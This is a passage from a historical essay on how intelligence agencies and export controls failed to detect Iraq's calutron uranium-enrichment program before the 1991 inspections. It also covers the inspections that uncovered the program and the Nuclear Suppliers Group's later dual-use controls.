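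The agencies did not doubt that Iraq wanted a bomb. A CIA paper from December 1988 on Iraq's goals after its war with Iran described chemical weapons as a "short-term fix" for Iraq and nuclear weapons as "the long-term deterrent," according to a summary by the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified American documents.

The 1989 estimate was roughly right about when Iraq might have a bomb. Albright's later calculation for Tarmiya, with a year or two added for trouble with the machines, puts the first 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium around the middle of the 1990s. But the agencies could not have arrived at their date that way. A later CIA assessment, declassified in 2023, judged that Iraq's centrifuge program had probably been on track to make enough HEU for a weapon "by the mid-to-late 1990s", the same range as in 1989. The agencies had most likely dated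 the centrifuge program, which they knew about, so their estimate did not help anyone who needed to know where Iraq was making the material.

### Centrifuge parts, capacitors and one shipment of pumps

Iraq's centrifuge program started in 1987 with an old, inefficient American design. By early 1988 its engineers had trouble making parts and running test machines, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. They looked for help abroad, and one of their most important contacts was H+H, a German firm that already worked for Iraq's missile and conventional arms makers.

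American intelligence noticed this effort fairly early. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Documents Show Bush Aides Favored Helping Iraq*, a top-secret assessment in April 1989 described Iraqi agents obtaining nuclear technology with specifications identical to those of Urenco, the European enrichment consortium. In September the CIA warned Secretary of State James Baker and other officials that Iraq was using front companies to buy nuclear weapons technology.

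Analysts had detected these purchases, but their warnings had little effect on policy. The Bush administration was trying to influence Saddam Hussein with credit and sales of American technology, and in late 1989 it was deciding whether to restore loan guarantees that Congress had banned. State Department officials reviewed the intelligence in mid-December and dismissed it, in part as a "recent rehashing of allegations" about long-standing Iraqi efforts. On January 5, 1990, a State Department memo told senior officials of new allegations that a rogue Urenco employee had supplied centrifuge components and technology through an elaborate network. Twelve days later, the president notified Congress that he was restoring the guarantees.

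Authorities did stop some of the trade soon afterward. According to the chairman of the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, they uncovered and halted Iraqi attempts to get centrifuge parts from German and Swiss suppliers in early 1990. Around the same time, authorities caught a purchase of capacitors for Iraq in a sting operation at London's Heathrow airport. Capacitors store electric charge and can release it in a sudden burst, which can fire a bomb's detonators at the same instant. The Heathrow capacitors were so well suited to this use that the chairman thought they were the first direct evidence that Iraq was designing a weapon.

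The loss seems to have hurt Iraq's bomb design work. When inspectors studied that work in late 1991, they found it advanced in metallurgy and chemistry but weaker in electronics. Davis and Kay write that Iraq was apparently having trouble developing adequate capacitors.

The record on centrifuges was much more mixed. Despite the seizures and warnings, Iraq had imported 300 tons of aluminum tube for centrifuge housings, enough for 2,500 machines, and enough magnet parts to make 10,000 motor stators. The inspectors also found many controlled goods, including maraging steel, a very strong alloy used for rotors, and machines for shaping rotor tubes. Several machine tools came with fittings that made sense only for centrifuge work. The inspectors thought some manufacturers might not have known that Iraq was the final customer, but they were certain that the intermediaries knew. Davis and Kay call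 this a glaring failure of export control. Governments had learned from monitoring that Iraq was building centrifuges, and roughly whose design it was using, but they had not kept the parts out.

In 1989, American customs officers also seized a shipment of 27 large diffusion pumps that were probably meant for the calutrons. Iraq had tried to buy them from CVC Products of Rochester, New York, and its engineers had expected no trouble over pumps. Specialists speculated at the time that the pumps were for an enrichment program, but there is no sign that any of them thought of calutrons until 1991.

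### The autumn of 1990

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee turned to the more urgent question of whether Iraq could make a bomb from the highly enriched reactor fuel it held under IAEA safeguards. The committee's paper, finished in November, concluded that Iraq had enough material for at least one device and the equipment to recover the uranium. The committee thought Iraq had probably not done all the work needed to be sure of a design. The agencies stood by their 1989 estimate, assuming no crash program.

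Iraq's leaders had ordered such a crash program in August. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that they wanted a weapon by April 1991, for use against the American-led forces gathering in the Gulf. Iraq hid the project until a senior aide to Saddam Hussein defected in August 1995. The committee had identified the right material and method, and had named the one condition that would upset its forecast, but it did not know that Iraq had already met that condition.

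### A stray attack on Tarmiya

During the war, which began in January 1991, analysts noticed Tarmiya as a large facility that might make centrifuges or missiles. Both guesses were reasonable, since centrifuges were the enrichment method Iraq was known to be pursuing and it had a large missile program. Davis and Kay do not explain what first drew attention to the site.

Early in the air campaign, an American plane diverted from another mission reportedly fired a few rockets into the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. The Iraqis probably expected a second attack, but their effort to save the equipment showed the Americans that it was valuable. Large air raids followed on Tarmiya and on Ash Sharqat, which had identical buildings. Iraqi staff at Tarmiya told the inspectors that the Americans had used B-52 bombers.

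Davis and Kay cite no document for the diverted plane, although both worked with American intelligence as inspectors and could have heard about it. If they are right, the attackers learned that Tarmiya was important before learning its purpose.

The raids wrecked the plants but missed most of the separators. Iraq had moved equipment into burial sites and warehouses, and Health.mil's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination* records that the coalition bombed none of these sites. American officials learned only in June 1991 that the calutrons had escaped detection and destruction, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported at the end of that month.

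### Two reviews with no calutrons

In March 1991, the month after the fighting ended, the CIA's Office of Scientific and Weapons Research completed a top-secret study of Iraq's weapons programs as they had stood on January 15, just before the air war. According to the National Security Archive, the office concluded that Iraq could probably develop nuclear weapons in the late 1990s if it combined its own resources with foreign technology acquired in secret. This date was close to the 1989 estimate, and if anything slightly later.

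The committee chairman's notes for April 24 show that he planned to tell the House subcommittee that no one knew where Iraq's safeguarded reactor fuel was. He also planned to say that the bombing had severely damaged or destroyed every known facility for recovering uranium from the fuel, so Iraq could not build a device in the near term. The committee believed that the war had delayed a bomb made with Iraq's own material until the next century.

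He also listed suspect nuclear sites outside Tuwaitha that the agencies had identified during the war and included in a February 14 report. Two were test areas for high explosives, at Al Qa Qaa and Al Hadre. The others were a "Baghdad Suspect Research Center," a "Mosul Unidentified Production Facility" and a "Samarra Suspect Centrifuge Production Facility."

The list names neither Tarmiya nor Ash Sharqat. The Samarra label resembles analysts' earlier misreading of Tarmiya, and Iraq did process uranium near Mosul, but the notes give no coordinates or descriptions, and nothing in them links either place to a calutron site. The word "including" introduces the list, and censors removed parts of the document before its release, so a fuller version may have named Tarmiya. Someone was still considering Tarmiya, because the UN Special Commission, which oversaw Iraq's disarmament, chose it for a short-notice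 visit three weeks later.

### The first inspection, May 1991

The inspections were a condition of the ceasefire. On April 3 the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable nuclear material and related facilities, and ordered the IAEA to inspect them. In its first declaration, on April 18, Iraq denied having any such material. In a second, on April 27, it admitted to some material and facilities beyond those the agency knew about.

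The Action Team began work in mid-April with four senior professionals, including its head, and two clerks. Most of what they knew came from earlier safeguards visits to Tuwaitha. Thorne writes that national governments now gave the team edited versions of their intelligence, and that this shaped one of its first objectives, to trace a suspected centrifuge enrichment program. The inspectors therefore started out expecting centrifuges, as the analysts had.

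Thirty-five inspectors reached Iraq on May 14. At Tuwaitha, every important building had taken a direct hit in the center. Iraqi staff led the team to the missing reactor fuel, which they had moved during the bombing and buried in pits on farmland, but they were less helpful about everything else. Some buildings looked as though someone had wrecked them further after the air raids and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide what had gone on inside. According to the United Nations report on the inspection, the Iraqi authorities had done extensive clearing during and after the war, and almost no records survived. The inspectors took samples and wiped surfaces for traces of material.

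According to the IAEA, the visit to Tarmiya was the trip's only short-notice inspection. Iraq told the inspectors that the plant made transformers. The site had well over a hundred transformers, so this story was more plausible than the one Iraq had given the plant's Yugoslav builders, but it did not explain why the buildings needed so much electricity or contained so many identical distribution cabinets.

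The team ruled out both wartime guesses, that Tarmiya was a centrifuge plant or that it was a missile factory. Four of the five major buildings had clearly never held process equipment, and the inspectors could not tell what had been in the fifth, the large hall between the two transformer buildings. When they left on May 22, they had no other explanation for the site.

### A defector and some old photographs

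While the first team was still in Iraq, an Iraqi fled the country and said he was an electrical engineer who had worked on a huge EMIS project. Davis and Kay write that his testimony made it much easier to understand Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat.

He was more reliable about the method and the sites than about the amount of uranium. According to press reports that June, he claimed that Iraq had secretly made 40 kg of HEU, but American officials familiar with his testimony doubted this even then. The total Iraq later declared was in grams. An engineer who had worked on one part of the project could well have known what the machines were but not how much they produced.

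Americans who had worked on the wartime calutrons now re-examined the photographs of the Tarmiya buildings that the first inspection team had brought back. According to a plant history column from Y-12, the old calutron plant at Oak Ridge, one of these veterans, the chemist John Googin, was asked in 1991 to help review the inspection data and photographs and quickly identified the places where Iraq was building separation plants. Jasny, in *John M. Googin 1922-1994*, confirms that Googin was at Y-12 in 1944, where his first job was to recover uranium-235 that had ended up outside the product, but does not mention Iraq.

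The Y-12 column calls for some caution because it was written to celebrate Googin. According to the column, missiles destroyed all the sites after he had identified them, but the big raids on the two plants came months before the inspectors took their photographs. In some versions of the story, a veteran recognizes the large iron discs that Iraq was hiding, but Thorne mentions only pictures of buildings, and the column does not mention discs. The evidence still seems solid that men who had run calutrons in the 1940s looked at a calutron hall in 1991 and helped others to see what it was.

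### The discs

Immediately after the first team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha and taking them away. Through May and early June, they repeatedly buried, uncovered and moved such objects there and near Tarmiya. Observers counted more than 20 of the objects on trucks, and another 50 to 80 trucks carrying boxed equipment under tarpaulins. The finished pole pieces of Iraq's large magnets were about 4.5 meters across, so they were hard to hide from satellites while cranes lifted them.

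The second inspection, which David Kay led from June 22, turned into a search for these discs. On June 23 his team went to a military camp at Abu Ghraib, where intelligence indicated the discs were, but the Iraqis refused them entry. The inspectors photographed boxes through the fence. As they drove around the camp looking for a better view, they heard heavy machinery start up inside. After the UN protested, they got in on June 26 and found the camp empty.

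The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992) describes how an American satellite that was still watching filmed cranes loading the discs onto tank transporters for the drive to another camp, and how a coded message reached Kay in Baghdad through the UN's logistics base in Bahrain. "They were giving raw intelligence data to people who didn't have security clearances," Kay told the newspaper. Before the war, the IAEA's directors had refused on principle to work with intelligence agencies, and the agencies would not have offered to work with the IAEA.

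Iraq had received at least six hours' notice before every earlier attempt. On June 28 the team gave none and appeared at the gate of a military transport compound at Fallujah, west of Baghdad. The guards again refused to let the team in, but allowed some of its members to climb a water tower just inside the fence. From the top they saw about a hundred trucks start up and leave through the back of the compound into the desert.

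Two inspectors drove after the convoy, going about 30 km around the camp and through village markets before they reached a motorway and caught up. The Iraqis had left in such a hurry that much of the equipment was only half covered, loading ramps hung loose, and several trucks had stalled. The inspectors photographed the whole convoy, and their film survived. Davis and Kay write that Iraqi security men shot at the photographers, then stopped and searched them. According to press accounts, the Iraqis fired into the air or over a UN vehicle.

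The pictures showed magnet parts, most of which had come from Tarmiya. When the UN demanded to see the trucks, Iraq assembled a substitute convoy at Fallujah. The inspectors spent two days examining it and found none of the things they had photographed. One caption in the United Nations' *Field Coverage* photographs still describes a truck from this inspection as part of the original convoy and states that the team found nothing suspicious on it.

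### The declaration of July 7

Hans Blix, the director general of the IAEA, went to Baghdad in the following days with a high-level UN delegation to press for a full account. He got no immediate answer. But the inspectors now had photographs, and the Security Council was threatening to tighten sanctions. On July 7, as a third inspection team was starting work, Iraq handed over a list of equipment and where to find it.

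Iraq admitted to three enrichment programs, using electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical methods, and to having separated some plutonium. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. Some of this came from Iraqi phosphate ores and the rest from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. Even so, Iraq maintained that it had complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A week later it added a list of the factories that had made the equipment.

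Iraqi engineers now gave the inspectors drawings and seminars on the calutrons and helped them recover the parts, most of which were buried at scattered sites in the desert. The Iraqis had tried to blow up some of the magnets, but the iron was too thick. A photograph at exportcontrols.info shows pole pieces and coils that Iraq set out in a field for the inspectors to examine.

The inspectors had no reason to trust the new list after what had happened at Fallujah, so they tested it by visiting the heavy workshops that had produced separator parts and working out how fast the workshops could have made them. The United Nations reported that the possible rates matched the quantities Iraq had declared. This gave some assurance that Iraq was not hiding another set of separators, but it could not rule out parts made in workshops the inspectors didn't know about.

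### The records in Baghdad

Through the summer Iraq denied that any of this had been for a weapon. The inspectors wanted documents, but the program's staff had been moving its files since the inspections began, and the teams found almost no paper in any laboratory or factory they entered.

In September Kay returned with 45 specialists, the largest nuclear team so far, and with addresses from intelligence sources. At dawn on September 23 they entered a design center in Baghdad and found reports on an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material. The reports covered calculations for the weapon and experiments on the explosive charges and firing equipment. The next morning the team searched buildings beside the headquarters of Iraq's internal security service, across the street from hotels where inspectors had been staying for months. There they found PC-3's purchasing and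 personnel records.

Some of the inspectors walked out with papers and computer disks hidden in their clothes. Iraqi officials then held the team in the parking lot for four days and demanded the documents back, while government-organized crowds demonstrated nearby. The inspectors had no fax machine, so they photographed some pages and read others aloud over a satellite telephone. Iraq's deputy prime minister accused Kay of working for the CIA. According to the Los Angeles Times, the team had reported its findings directly to the US State Department, and the United Nations later apologized for that. The siege ended when both sides agreed to copy the documents.

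In October Iraq acknowledged that it had done research on making a nuclear weapon. About 70,000 pages went to Vienna, where the IAEA began translating them to reconstruct how Iraq had bought its equipment and judge which suppliers had known what they were selling. Most of the purchasing records were still missing.

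## Why the purchases raised no alarm

For eight years Iraq bought goods for its calutrons from firms in at least a dozen countries, and no government seems to have worked out what the goods were for. Five explanations are common. No control list named the goods, so no license application reached a government. Experts thought EMIS too inefficient for anyone to choose. Each supplier and each country saw only a fragment of what Iraq was buying. The United States favored Iraq in its 1980–1988 war with Iran and had little wish to investigate. The Iraqis were also good at keeping secrets.

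There is some evidence for all five explanations, so support for one does not rule out the others. It is more useful to ask what else should have happened if one were the main reason. The centrifuge program offers a comparison. Iraq ran it in the same years, with similar secrecy and the same foreign governments watching, but control lists named important centrifuge parts and analysts expected Iraq to want them.

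### Goods that needed no license

Inspectors later found plenty of controlled centrifuge goods in Iraq, which suggests that gaps in the control lists were not the main reason the purchases raised no alarm. Iraq did have some trouble buying listed goods. The calutron program settled for a lower grade of graphite to avoid needing a permit, and foreign authorities stopped some of the parts meant for centrifuges.

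According to Albright, Iraq set out in the late 1980s to buy components for 50 centrifuges in Europe, along with materials and parts for a few thousand more. It got some of these components by giving drawings of individual ones to four firms in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Iraq had ordered machine tools from some of these firms, and it asked for the components as samples of what a particular tool could make.

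Iraq also had financial influence over at least one supplier, the German firm H+H, which had seven employees and had sold about a million marks' worth of goods in 1984. In 1987 H+H won an Iraqi contract worth 27.4 million marks for machines to make missile tubes. When the banks refused to finance the work, an Iraqi company lent H+H the money and took half the firm for ten years. H+H later agreed to supply a machine tool for centrifuge rotors. Export licensing relies on exporters to come forward, and H+H's dependence on Iraqi money gave it a strong reason not to.

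Whether people could recognize a part may have mattered more than whether it was on an export control list. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that in April 1989 weapons experts "peppered" the US Department of Energy with calls about Iraq's nuclear shopping list. The most alarming items were carbon-fiber centrifuge rotors, whose purpose was clear to anyone who knew centrifuges, with or without a license application. The department's chief export control officer, Bryan Siebert, warned his superiors that Iraq had "a major effort under way to produce nuclear weapons."

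An EMIS entry on the control lists in the 1980s would have given suppliers a reason to hesitate and officials something to review. Judging by Iraq's centrifuge program, it would have made detection more likely but not certain, and Iraq would still have bought much of what it wanted. Control lists also shrank at times. On July 1, 1990, a month before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Cocom, the Western allies' committee on strategic exports, dropped its controls on thirty categories of equipment. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, almost all of them could be used to make nuclear weapons or long-range missiles.

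### A method no one was looking for

If disbelief in EMIS was to blame, we would expect people to have misread good evidence of it as a sign of methods they considered more likely. This happened with the pumps that American customs seized in 1989 and with Tarmiya during the war. The inspectors who visited Tarmiya in May 1991 could not explain the site at all.

By the time of that visit, most of the other explanations no longer applied. The inspectors did not need a license application to learn about the site, they could see all of it, and several of their governments had just fought a war against Iraq. Secrecy still mattered, because the Iraqis had removed the separators. The stripped buildings baffled the inspectors, but the calutron veterans could make sense of photographs of them because they had calutrons in mind, perhaps after the defector's testimony had pointed them in that direction.

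Published opinion had discouraged people from thinking of calutrons. A 1983 review by Krass and other specialists, quoted by Erkman and colleagues, called the calutron "no longer a viable process" for enriching uranium, although it also noted that electromagnetic processes were "again under serious consideration." The dismissal made sense for anyone who wanted to sell reactor fuel, but Erkman and colleagues point out that Iraq, like the United States in the Second World War, wanted material for a bomb at any cost.

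The belief that an industrial EMIS plant would be very difficult to conceal may have done as much harm. According to Erkman and colleagues, every analysis had reached that conclusion. An analyst who accepted it could expect to see the plant itself, and had less reason to study purchases of iron and copper. *Lessons from Iraq* (2017), by the American energy research institute RMI, notes that infrared sensors could probably detect a working plant, but that the plant could be mistaken for a civilian metallurgical or electrochemical works. Tarmiya had only eight of its 90 separators installed, so it would also have given off far less heat than a finished plant.

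Some specialists took the method seriously. The unpublished American studies of the late 1970s had warned of its secret use, and in July 1982 Gsponer and a colleague, Bhupendra Jasani, proposed a study to the director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that would have covered the same danger. But this did not change what most analysts expected. Expert disbelief does not explain why the suppliers stayed silent, since a foundry manager or copper salesman probably had no opinion about enrichment methods.

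### People who saw more than one piece

Splitting orders among suppliers protects a secret only if someone who had seen more of the program would have become suspicious. A few firms did see more: the European foundry received two matching orders, Outokumpu was the only known supplier of hollow copper conductor, and the Yugoslav builders had plans of Tarmiya. None of them seems to have alerted a government.

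Suppliers who had doubts sometimes raised them with the customer. A customer will usually offer reassurance when asked, and he also learns what aroused suspicion. In 1989, 22 members of the centrifuge program attended a course at Interatom, a German firm that built centrifuge cascades for Urenco. Albright reports that an Interatom official became suspicious and told one of the Iraqi leaders that his colleagues were asking sensitive questions. The leader then told his colleagues to be more careful. The head of IONEX had similarly raised his doubts with his customer in the 1970s.

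Fragmentation mattered more among governments, where nobody had the job of comparing a Finnish copper contract with a German pump order and an American contract for power supplies. Governments also kept information from the IAEA. Jon Jennekens, the agency's retired head of safeguards, complained in 1993 that the Americans and British had known what Iraq was doing from the capacitor sting at Heathrow but had never told the agency's secretariat. The IAEA had the authority to call for special inspections, but Davis and Kay write that it had never done so, and that there was no record of any treaty member requesting one in Iraq or presenting data that warranted one.

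But Iraq scattered its centrifuge orders too, and governments noticed those.

### What Washington let through

Davis and Kay suggest that the American tilt toward Iraq may have helped the program, and that annoyance with Israel within the IAEA after the Osirak raid may have helped too. If the tilt was decisive, we would expect to find that American officials received warnings about Iraq and set them aside. The licensing record has many examples of this.

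From 1985 to 1990 the US Department of Commerce licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq, mostly dual-use items. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* analyzes the list of licenses that Commerce released in March 1991. A committee that included the Pentagon, the arms control agency and the intelligence agencies was supposed to evaluate nuclear-related exports, but it reviewed only 24 of the 771 cases that Commerce approved. Iraq's atomic energy commission bought a $2.8 million computer that never went to the committee, although a $24,390 computer did.

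Some buyers barely hid the military purpose of their orders. One ordered machine tools and lasers for military repairs and gave "rocketcases" as an example. Another wanted quartz crystals for "components in a ground radar system," and the Commerce Department approved the sale in ten days. In early 1989 the CIA called the export agencies to a special meeting on Iraq. Commerce refused to attend, saying its "judgment might be contaminated."

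Other buyers stated a civilian purpose, and officials accepted it. In 1989 Iraq ordered $1 million of time-delay relays that had to work at 350,000 feet from Struthers Dunn, a New Jersey firm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Warning, U.S. OKd Sale of Missile Parts to Iraq*, the executive who negotiated the sale told the Commerce and State departments and the Customs Service that the relays could be used in missiles. Iraq had declared "heavy industrial use," and the executive said officials told him there was no reason to bar the export if the buyer stated a civilian use.

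The same year, Consarc, another New Jersey firm, told Commerce that a furnace it hoped to sell to Iraq could aid a nuclear program. Iraq said it wanted the furnace to make artificial limbs for war victims, and Commerce replied that the furnace needed no license. The White House stopped the shipment in the summer of 1990, after someone outside the government told the Pentagon about it.

The Wisconsin Project argues for tighter export controls, and some of its claims about how Iraq used the equipment are conjecture. Its figures, however, come from Commerce's own list. Officials who had been involved blamed one another:

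- Dennis Kloske, a Commerce undersecretary, testified that from early 1990 his department had wanted an embargo on advanced dual-use sales to Iraq, but that the State Department had repeatedly blocked it with White House support. A State Department official replied that the hearing had been staged to flatter Commerce.
- Stephen Bryen, who had run technology security at the Pentagon, testified that the Pentagon had objected to about 40 percent of the Iraqi license applications it saw, as The Texas Observer (1992) reported.
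- A White House memo, which the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Used American-Built Plant to Develop A-Arms* quotes, denied that American technology had contributed "in any significant way" to Iraq's military capabilities. The State Department had been less confident. In July 1990 its Middle East experts told Secretary of State Baker that 73 export licenses for Iraqi facilities were "probably proliferation related," according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

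This record mostly concerns computers, electronics and machine tools, but it apparently includes two organizations from the calutron program. Nassr, the buyer that mentioned rocket cases, was the arms manufacturer whose foundry cast magnet iron for Tarmiya. Salah al Din, the buyer of the crystals, seems to be the establishment where the program trained technical staff. Officials who read these applications would have learned, correctly, that the two buyers worked on missiles and radar, but nothing about calutrons.

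A license requirement for calutron goods, imposed on nuclear grounds, would probably not have stopped Universal Voltronics from selling Iraq its power supplies. Iraq's end-use statement mentioned radio-frequency heating and high-voltage tests, which was far more believable than the claim of heavy industry at 350,000 feet that officials did accept.

American favor toward Iraq explains less about the calutron purchases, because most of the parts came from Europe and Japan, where American officials did not license exports. European governments had their own reasons to leave exporters alone. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, writes that the United States apparently began complaining in 1984 that West German companies were central to Iraq's chemical weapons program. West Germany took no serious action and let the companies operate for years.

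When officials choose to overlook something, they often leave a record of having known it. In 1983 Washington had intelligence that Iraq was using chemical weapons "almost daily." A State Department account published by the National Security Archive shows that the administration decided to limit its response to "close monitoring." In January 1990 the president restored loan guarantees to Iraq even though Iraq's acting finance minister had said the country no longer needed the credit, according to a cable described by the Los Angeles Times (1992). No comparable document about calutrons has come to light. Sympathy for Iraq may have made agencies look less closely, but that would leave little trace in the files.

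### Secrecy that failed elsewhere

Iraq took great care to hide its calutron purchases, but it took similar care over the centrifuges and failed to conceal them. Centrifuge parts needed a better cover story because very few customers have an innocent use for a rotor, while almost any heavy industry might want rough iron castings. Iraq's precautions also do not explain why nobody asked about the hollow copper, which had worried the Iraqis themselves.

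Iraq was more successful at keeping its own people quiet. Davis and Kay report an estimate of 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers for the whole nuclear program, yet the engineer who fled in May 1991 is the first insider on record as telling a foreign government about the calutrons. The calutron team also had fewer foreigners who might reveal its work, because it could start from published American reports, while the centrifuge team depended on German experts for its designs.

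Secrecy, scattered orders and American favor toward Iraq affected both programs, so they can't explain why analysts noticed the centrifuges and missed the calutrons. The programs differed in whether the control lists named their parts, whether specialists expected to see those parts, and how easily analysts could tell what a part was for. These differences are hard to separate because committees listed the parts that specialists already associated with enrichment. The inspectors' confusion at Tarmiya suggests that specialists' expectations mattered most. American favor does help explain why governments did so little about the centrifuges after noticing them.

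### Who could have recognized what

The purchases and other signs of the program reached different people, and some reached nobody who could use them.

| Signal | Who held it | What it could have suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching orders for soft iron | European foundry | Several very large magnets | The foundry filled both orders |
| About 800 tonnes of hollow copper conductor | Outokumpu | Several very large magnets | The firm showed no suspicion |
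| Very stable high-voltage power supplies | Universal Voltronics | A more exacting use than heating | The firm accepted the end-use statement |
| 27 large diffusion pumps | American customs | A large vacuum installation | Specialists guessed at enrichment, but not calutrons |
| Request for five tonnes of LEU | Brazil | A hidden enrichment plant | Brazil declined |
| Buildings at Tarmiya | Wartime analysts | An industrial process that used a great deal of power | Analysts suspected centrifuges or missiles |
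| Iron, copper, pumps and power supplies together | Nobody | Calutrons or a large accelerator | Nobody put them together |

The suppliers had the most specific information about the purchases but knew little about enrichment. The reasonable response would have been to ask their own governments, which would have needed someone who knew that large magnets can be used to enrich uranium.

The closest any government came to discovering the calutron program was when American authorities seized a shipment of vacuum pumps. They knew the manufacturer's name, and their specialists suspected the pumps were meant for enrichment. But centrifuge plants also need vacuum pumps, and Iraq was known to want centrifuges, so the specialists had no obvious reason to look for another explanation.

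Davis and Kay did not settle whether the quantities Iraq bought should have raised questions in the intelligence agencies. Iraq's imports of hollow conductor averaged about 100 tonnes a year, which by weight alone would not have stood out among the other copper imports of a country with a growing arms industry. The number of power supplies Iraq imported was almost no clue at all, because it bought about 40 abroad and planned to build the rest.

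The weight of the iron was revealing once someone knew it was for magnets. Iraq imported 5,600 tonnes of soft iron for its calutrons, as much as the weight of 14 of the 400-ton magnets in the largest separators that Soviet physicists described in 1958. A government that knew Iraq was buying this much magnet iron, along with hollow conductor, would have had good reason to ask what the magnets were for. Iraq could have repeated its old story about an accelerator, but the government could then have asked to see the accelerator.

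Nothing released so far shows that any government had collected this information. The agencies were apparently not looking for EMIS and had not asked for the facts that would have formed a pattern, so they probably did not overlook one in their own files. Not looking for EMIS was still a failure, because American specialists had identified the danger a decade earlier.

### The claim that governments knew

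Gsponer doubts that Western agencies missed the calutrons. In the report he wrote with Erkman and others, he argues that the program's existence was "useful as a foreign policy tool." He finds it improbable that a program that cost over $10 billion and employed at least 10,000 people went undetected, or that only a few outsiders like himself knew of Iraq's interest in the method. He doubts that the most important discoveries of 1991 depended on two defectors, and suspects that the inspections served to hide how much Western intelligence already knew. He also asks how President Bush could have suggested before the war that Iraq was only months from a bomb.

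He argues that Western governments also had a motive, because they were moving from preventing the spread of nuclear weapons to using force against countries that sought them. Bombing Osirak had done Israel serious political harm, so a government that planned to intervene needed a clearer case. On this account, the West let the calutron program grow until it could justify an attack, or waited for Saddam Hussein to make a mistake such as invading Kuwait.

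Governments did know that Iraq wanted a bomb and did withhold information from the IAEA. But the size of the whole nuclear program does not show that they knew about its calutrons, since they knew about the centrifuges and other work at Tuwaitha. Jennekens's complaint, which Gsponer cites, was about capacitors for a detonator.

A simpler explanation for Bush's warnings is that he wanted to emphasize the danger, which he could have done by pointing to Iraq's safeguarded reactor fuel without knowing of any secret plant. American analysts were studying that fuel that autumn and doubted that Iraq had a workable design. Bush's warnings were more alarming than their assessment, which suggests that he exaggerated rather than that he knew of a secret plant.

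Public surprise is weak evidence that officials were unaware of the program, because they could have feigned it. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* calls the EMIS program the biggest shock of the postwar inspections, but Gsponer would also expect people to say that. Secret assessments are better evidence because they were not written for the public. The released notes for the April 1991 briefing by the chairman of the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee do not mention calutrons. Censors removed some passages, and the briefing was classified only as secret, so a few officials could have known more. If so, either they kept it from the chairman or he misled Congress in a closed session.

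The bombing is even harder to reconcile with Gsponer's theory. Military planners who knew that Tarmiya was Iraq's main enrichment plant would have made it an early target. By Davis and Kay's account, the heavy raids came only after a stray attack had shown that the site mattered, and the coalition never bombed the places where Iraq hid the separators. Davis and Kay also say that the coalition successfully attacked most of the sites that made feed material and parts for the enrichment programs, but several of the workshops belonged to state arms manufacturers, which the coalition had other reasons to attack.

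The motive Gsponer attributes to governments also fits poorly with what they did in 1990. They stopped centrifuge parts, seized capacitors and blocked the furnaces, all of which would have slowed a program they supposedly wanted to advance. If Washington wanted a justification for war, evidence of a secret plant for making bomb uranium would have been the best it could publish that autumn, but it published none.

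Waiting would also have been dangerous, because no outside government could have counted on Saddam Hussein to make the mistake of invading Kuwait before Iraq acquired nuclear weapons. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, a summary of her book *Unclear Physics*, Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq would most likely have acquired them in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded.

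The change in Albright's verdict gives Gsponer some support. In 1992 Albright and Hibbs wrote that the agencies had concentrated on centrifuges and "missed the calutron effort completely." A year later Albright was more critical, saying that governments had not aggressively pursued leads about Iraq's nuclear work and had known enough before the invasion of Kuwait to justify some sort of intervention. But both judgments can be right, because governments could have acted on what they knew about the centrifuges even if they knew nothing about the calutrons.

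## What changed after 1991, and how the lesson was used in 2002

The governments that issued export guidelines in 1978 became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The group's own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes it as inactive between 1978 and 1991. Iraq was one reason for its revival, although the history does not name the country. Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), had bought dual-use items (goods with both civilian and weapons uses) that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build equipment that the guidelines did cover.

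### The Warsaw agreement

The other reason predated the discovery of the calutrons. In 1990 a committee at the NPT review conference recommended that governments coordinate their controls on goods the treaty did not mention, such as tritium, a form of hydrogen used in some weapons. The suppliers took up dual-use goods at a meeting in 1991 and negotiated for a year. In Warsaw on April 3, 1992, 27 countries adopted a list of about 65 items. In its public statement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992) called it the most important export control initiative of recent years. Every country with an identified firm that sold metal or equipment for the calutrons took part, except China. In July the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the members intended to apply the new controls by the end of the year (Hansard 1992).

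Unlike the 1978 guidelines, the new list covers ordinary industrial goods that meet stated technical limits. Members keep these limits narrow and list only goods they consider both "significant" and "controllable."

The agreement also dealt with the problem that no government had seen more than a fragment of Iraq's purchases. Members now tell one another when they refuse a license for a dual-use item, and must consult the government that refused before they approve the same sale. This makes it harder for a buyer refused in one country to get the item in another. But members share this information only after a refusal, and in the 1980s hardly any of the calutron goods needed a license, so there would have been few refusals to report.

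Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also revise their lists far more often than they once did. They publish agreed changes every year after their annual meeting (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The group announced its latest update of the dual-use list in July 2025.

### The new entries and Iraq's old orders

EMIS now has its own entry on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list. The July 2023 edition, *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), covers any electromagnetic separator with ion sources that can provide a total beam current of 50 milliamperes or more. The entry applies whether the sources are inside or outside the magnetic field, and whether the machine is new or second-hand.

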